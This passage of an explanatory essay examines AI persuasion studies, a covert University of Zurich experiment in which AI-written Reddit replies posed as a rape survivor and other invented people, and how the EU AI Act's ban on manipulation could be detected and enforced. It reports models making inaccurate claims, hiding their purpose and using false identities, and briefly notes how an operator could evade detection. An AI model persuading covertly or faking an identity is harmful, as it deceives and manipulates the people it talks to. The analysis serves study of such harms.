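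Hackenburg and colleagues also counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The comparison between instructions is experimental, but this figure is a correlation. An instruction to use evidence may change a model's tone and structure as well as its number of claims, and participants may also have been impressed by how knowledgeable the model seemed.

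When the AI persuaders gave more information, it was often less accurate. Another language model rated the claims, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81 percent of all claims as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share was 62 percent when the researchers told it to use information and 78 percent under other instructions.

That version made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use information and fewer than 10 otherwise. If the numbers were exactly 25 and 10, the instruction would give a participant about 16 accurate claims instead of 8, but also 9 or 10 inaccurate ones instead of 2.

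The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers controlled for the total number of claims, conversations with a higher number of inaccurate claims were not more persuasive. They also told one model to make up information, and it was no more persuasive than when they told it to use facts. This test is weak, since the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

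Finally, the researchers estimated that combining the most persuasive model, instruction, training and tailoring could shift opinions by about 16 points on average, and by 26 among people who had initially disagreed. With this combination, the models made about 22 claims per conversation, and 30 percent of the claims were inaccurate.

These effects were measured in paid study participants. It is unclear how many people would otherwise choose to spend nine minutes discussing politics with a chatbot, or would keep reading through twenty statistics.

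### Is factual persuasion manipulation?

There is a good case that persuading people with factual claims isn't manipulation. A claim that someone can check is much closer to rational persuasion than a guilt trip is, and people should change their minds when they learn something relevant. If facts persuade better than psychological tactics, this is in some ways good news about voters. Inaccurate claims are a fault, but a speaker can make them without manipulating anybody.

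The opposing argument is that the models did manipulate participants. Each was instructed to persuade people of a given position, so it didn't choose its facts to give a fair account. With 25 claims in nine minutes, a participant has about 22 seconds to consider each one, even without typing a reply. That is too little time to weigh the evidence, and the participant may give in to its volume. In one version of the experiment, a program also predicted which of at least 12 possible replies would change the participant's mind most, and the model sent that one. Choosing replies for their persuasive effect, whether or not they offer good reasons, is close to what Klenk counts as manipulation.

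A barrister also selects facts for one side, and few people call that manipulation. But a jury knows the barrister's job and hears from the other side. A chatbot would be in a similar position if it announced its purpose and directed users to the best opposing arguments, but not if it seemed to offer neutral help.

Whether a conversation is manipulative therefore depends largely on what the model leaves out and what it lets the user believe about its purpose. A chatbot could give someone 25 accurate facts about Mill Road and never mention that crashes had fallen. Hackenburg and colleagues counted the claims and measured their accuracy, but didn't assess whether together they gave a fair picture, so nobody knows how many of these conversations were manipulative in that sense.

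A toxicity classifier would probably find very little in polite political argument, and a judge looking for guilt-tripping or false urgency might do no better. A fact-checker could find the inaccurate claims, which made up nearly a third of all claims in the most persuasive conversations. Ordinary fact-checking is therefore more useful against this kind of persuasion than against accurate vaccine headlines.

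### False speakers on r/changemyview

Participants in the DeepMind and Hackenburg experiments knew that they were talking to a machine. But between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written replies on the Reddit forum r/changemyview without telling its users. The forum has almost 4 million members, who post opinions and invite others to argue against them. Someone who finds a reply convincing awards it a "delta".

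*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' preliminary summary, describes how language models wrote 16 possible replies to each post and another model chose the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winning reply for harmful content, and an account posted it, typically after a delay of about 15 minutes.

| | Share of comments that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| **Reply based on the post alone** | 17% |
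| **Reply tailored to the user's inferred age, politics and other traits** | 18% |
| **Reply from a model trained on past successful comments** | 9% |
| **Human users** | 3% |

The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because users later deleted the rest. If the three groups were about equal in size and none of the deleted posts had led to a delta, the overall rate would fall from about 15 percent to 7 percent, still more than twice the human rate. The comparison with people was not randomised. The human figure includes every direct reply to a post, however careless, while each AI reply had been chosen over 15 others. A delta may also reflect appreciation of a good argument more than a lasting change of mind.

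Readers took into account more than the text of the replies. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the accounts posed as, among others, a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. A forum moderator gave "I am a sexual assault survivor" as an example of what the bots wrote.

If a real survivor had written that sentence, it would be honest testimony and readers would have good reason to give it weight, but it is a lie when a language model writes it. A classifier that sees only the comment can't tell the two apart, because the words are identical. A fact-checker couldn't easily check the claim either, because Reddit users are anonymous and an invented person has no past to look up.

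*How Far Did They Go?* (2026) examines how the 34 accounts used identity to claim authority in their 1,532 comments. But the experiment didn't randomly assign identities to replies, so we can't tell from the comments how many deltas the same arguments would have earned without the false identities.

According to the researchers, no user said they suspected that AI had written the comments. Reddit might have caught the accounts by looking for ones that claimed incompatible life stories in different threads or nearly always replied after a similar delay. Both checks require an account's history, and a more careful operator could pass them by keeping each account's identity consistent and varying its reply times.

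The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025 and complained to the university, which gave the lead researcher a formal warning. The researchers then decided not to publish their results, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The university had called the risks minimal, but Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, argued that the deception had done harm.

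### What the EU's ban asks of a detector

That disagreement matters in law, because the European Union bans AI manipulation only when several conditions are met together. Under Article 5 of its AI Act, whose prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025, the system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. These must materially distort people's behaviour, or be intended to distort it, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The distortion must also be, in the law firm Wiggin's summary, "causing or reasonably likely to cause significant harm".

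| Condition | Evidence that could show it |
|---|---|
| **Technique** | The conversation, the system's instructions, and whom or what it claims to be |
| **Distorted behaviour** | A comparison with similar people who did not encounter the technique |
| **Significant harm** | What people lost, how many were affected, and whether the loss can be reversed |

A cue detector can provide only some of the evidence for the first row, since it would miss a false identity, and none for the other two. The DeepMind experiments show how to get evidence for the second row. No ethical experiment can fully supply the evidence for the third, because researchers may not deliberately cause serious harm. Akbulut and colleagues had participants risk about a dollar, so they have to extrapolate from that to decisions about real savings.

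The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the ban, though they aren't binding. They cover physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, according to Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The factors to consider include the severity and scale of the harm, how vulnerable the people are, and whether effects build up over time. A financial chatbot that leads one wealthy customer to a slightly worse fund would probably fall outside the ban, but the same words sent to thousands of pensioners might not, even though a detector would give them the same score in both cases.

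The law is easier to apply when it comes to intent. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that lawmakers widened the original proposal to include systems that distort behaviour without anyone intending it. An investigator therefore doesn't have to prove the company's intent, which a transcript would rarely reveal.

The ban applies to AI systems, so it wouldn't cover a misleading headline or a comment about Mill Road that a person wrote unaided. It also allows some persuasion. According to DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, the guidelines describe lawful persuasion as an appeal to reason and emotion that also explains the AI system's objectives and how it works.

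A missing explanation is much easier to detect than significant harm. An auditor can compare a chatbot's instructions with what it tells users about its purpose. The steered Gemini models would fail that check because their goals were hidden, and the Reddit accounts would fail because they claimed to be people. Failing wouldn't by itself make a system illegal, since the other conditions would also have to be met. But the check would reveal concealment that toxicity scores and counts of manipulative cues can't measure.
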